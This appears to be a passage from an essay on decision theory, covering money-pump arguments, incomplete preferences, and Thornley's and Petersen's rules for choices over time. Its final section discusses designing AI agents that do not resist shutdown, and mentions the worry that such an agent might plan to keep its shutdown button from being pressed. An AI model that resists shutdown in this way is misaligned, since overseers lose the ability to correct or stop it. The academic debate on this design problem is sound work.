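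The rule also solves the problem in Gustafsson's longer series. If Ana refuses A, she won't accept the job worth 9, and if she refuses B, she won't accept B with lower pay. So refusing the first offer can lead only to B or A+. Neither is worse than A, and she prefers A+ to A. The precautionary reasoning that led her to accept the first offer now leads her to refuse it.

Thornley shows that the rule never requires Ana to act against a preference if her preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she looks ahead. Suppose she has turned down an option X. At least one later option must not be worse than X, or she would have foreseen this and kept X. She also can't prefer an option the rule forbids to one it allows. The forbidden option is worse than X, so if she preferred it to the allowed option, the allowed option would by transitivity be worse than X too, and the rule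 would forbid it.

The rule does make Ana's choice depend on an option she can no longer have. It forbids her to swap B for A after giving up A+, but would allow the swap if she had held B from the start. Elga objected to Plan for the same reason, and Gustafsson says A+ is now a sunk cost for her.

A defender of incomplete preferences can give the same reply as a resolute chooser, that the rule only settles a choice Ana's values leave open. This seems to be enough of a defense, because the money-pump argument has to show that Ana's preferences force her to lose, and they do not if she may follow the rule. But the reply does not show that she would be irrational to break the rule.

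Gustafsson holds that the first swap is irrational even for someone who is certain in advance how she will settle such choices, because his premises do not mention what she expects. This is hard to accept. If Ana could choose directly between A+ and B, she would be free to choose B, so it is unclear why she may not swap A+ for B when she is certain that she will keep B. If she then surprised herself by swapping B for A, the mistake would seem to lie in the second choice or in her confidence, not in the first.

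Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* also defends incomplete preferences, using a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari. Bradley argues that people who cannot compare the two can still choose rationally over time, and suggests that the relation between preference and permission is subtler than most theories assume. Under Thornley's rule, for example, Ana has no preference between B and A, but after giving up A+ she is permitted to choose only B.

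*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, also rejects separability, but to defend circular preferences. Its example is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If she knows the whole series of trades, she can decide not to end up paying for the pizza she started with. But the post concedes that she may have to choose a pizza she likes less than another on offer. Thornley's rule never requires Ana to make such a choice, so one can accept his defence of incomplete preferences and still consider circular ones irrational.

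### Plans and chance

The simple rule fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose Ana turns down A+ for an even chance of a job worth 20. If she loses, she can choose between jobs worth 9 and 6. The gamble has an expected utility of 14.5, so she was right to take it. But if she loses, the rule forbids her to take either remaining job, because both are worse than A+.

Petersen avoids this by applying the idea to whole plans. At each choice, Ana considers the acceptable plans still open to her and picks any that was not earlier worse than another of them. To decide which plans are acceptable, Petersen adapts a rule from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The rule first excludes every option that she likes less than another, and then any option that she considers exactly as good as an excluded one.

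Petersen proves that people who follow his rule never end up with a plan when they preferred another available one. To simplify the proofs, he assumes that their probabilities are exact and only their utilities are imprecise. The result holds for people who look ahead, and also for people who pick the best-looking plan at each step, provided that the chance of an event does not depend on what they plan to do after it. He also shows that without the rule's clause about earlier plans, looking ahead is not enough to guarantee this result.

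These rules protect Ana only from beaten outcomes, so she can still make choices that have no common quantization. Suppose job B is in a city and is worth *v* to her. Job C is in a village, and the more she would enjoy city life, the less she would enjoy the village, so C is worth 22 − *v*. Job D, in a small town, is worth exactly 10. She holds an offer of C, swaps it for B and then swaps B for D. The first swap is best only if *v* is at least 11, and the second only if *v* is at most 10, so no single value of *v* makes both swaps best.

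Neither C nor B is better than D under every quantization, so Thornley's rule allows both swaps. But D is never the best of the three jobs. B is better than D if *v* is above 10, and C is better if *v* is 10 or less, because C is then worth at least 12. A person who thinks that one quantization should support all her choices therefore needs a stricter rule than Thornley's.

### Does a long series of offers complete her preferences?

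Thornley's rule restricts Ana a little more each time she turns down an offer. Suppose she gives up A+ for B, then refuses versions of job A worth 12 and 13. The rule then forbids her to accept any version worth less than 13, as if B were worth at least 13 to her. A long enough series of offers might seem to give B an exact value. Petersen calls this worry *trammelling*.

Although the rule stops Ana from accepting inferior versions of each job, it does not require her to rank the best versions she has seen. If the recruiter again offers the version of job A worth 13, she may accept it and later swap back to B. If B had an exact value for her, she would be willing to swap in both directions only if that value were 13, and then even a small pay rise in one job would decide between them. For Ana, a small pay rise need not decide it.

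Petersen proves a general result of this kind for series in which new offers come as a surprise and chance plays no part. Suppose the options fall into classes, and a person can rank any two options from the same class but no two from different classes. However long the series, she may always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes. If the surprises bring no new options, her freedom does not shrink.

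The classes are a significant assumption, because large bonuses would break them. Ana prefers a version of job A worth 20 to both A+ and B, but she can't rank A+ against B. The theorem therefore covers her only if the bonuses on offer are too small for her to rank any version of A against any version of B.

For the case where someone knows the whole series of choices in advance, Petersen gives an argument, not a theorem. Such a person can choose any acceptable plan at the start, so carrying one out does not reveal a new preference. Petersen compares her to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone the other way. In a comment on the article, John Wentworth objects that this only moves the trammelling to the start, because once the person has picked a plan, she behaves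 as if she had complete preferences that fit it.

An example with chance supports Wentworth. Suppose Ana will choose once between B and a version of job A whose value will be drawn at random from the whole numbers 6 to 14, all equally likely. She can plan to take either A or B at each of the nine values, which makes 512 possible plans. Planning to take B if A is worth 12 but A if it is worth 8 would be a mistake, because the reverse would give her B just as often and leave her better off by 4/9 on average, whatever *v* is. Only ten plans avoid such mistakes. In each, she picks a cut-off and takes A if it is worth more than the cut-off, and B otherwise. Someone with an exact value for B might make each of these plans, depending on what that value was.

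The simple version of the rule does not prevent this mistake, because Ana chooses only once and has turned nothing down. Petersen's version does, because it compares plans. Before Ana settles on a cut-off, her preferences are incomplete, since she may be unable to rank a cut-off of 8 against one of 12, even if someone offers her a small payment to use one of them. Once she has settled on one, an observer could not distinguish her from someone with an exact value for B. The pressure to use a cut-off is weaker if some of the values are much more likely than others, because swapping her answers for two values would then also change her chance of getting B.

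### The dispute about artificial agents

Part of this literature comes from a debate about artificial intelligence. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if an agent never follows a dominated strategy, we can view it as maximising expected utility. One of his examples is a trader who starts with eight apples and an orange, makes three exchanges at inconsistent rates and ends with five apples and an orange. Thornley replies that no theorem establishes the general claim. Some of the theorems people cite don't concern dominated strategies, others restrict only an agent's beliefs, and the closest one assumes complete preferences. An agent with incomplete preferences could avoid dominated strategies by following Thornley's rule.

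Thornley hopes to design agents that do not resist being shut down because their incomplete preferences include no preference between longer and shorter runs. Wentworth worries that such an agent might still settle on a plan that keeps its shutdown button from being pressed, and Petersen answers that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all*, a forum post from May 2026, accepts that a rule about past choices can prevent exploitation, and recommends arguing instead about which agents are easier to train and more attractive to deploy. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained to choose at random between shorter and longer games. He objects that these agents would still choose at random even if the longer games let them collect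 far more coins, so the method could make agents much less useful.
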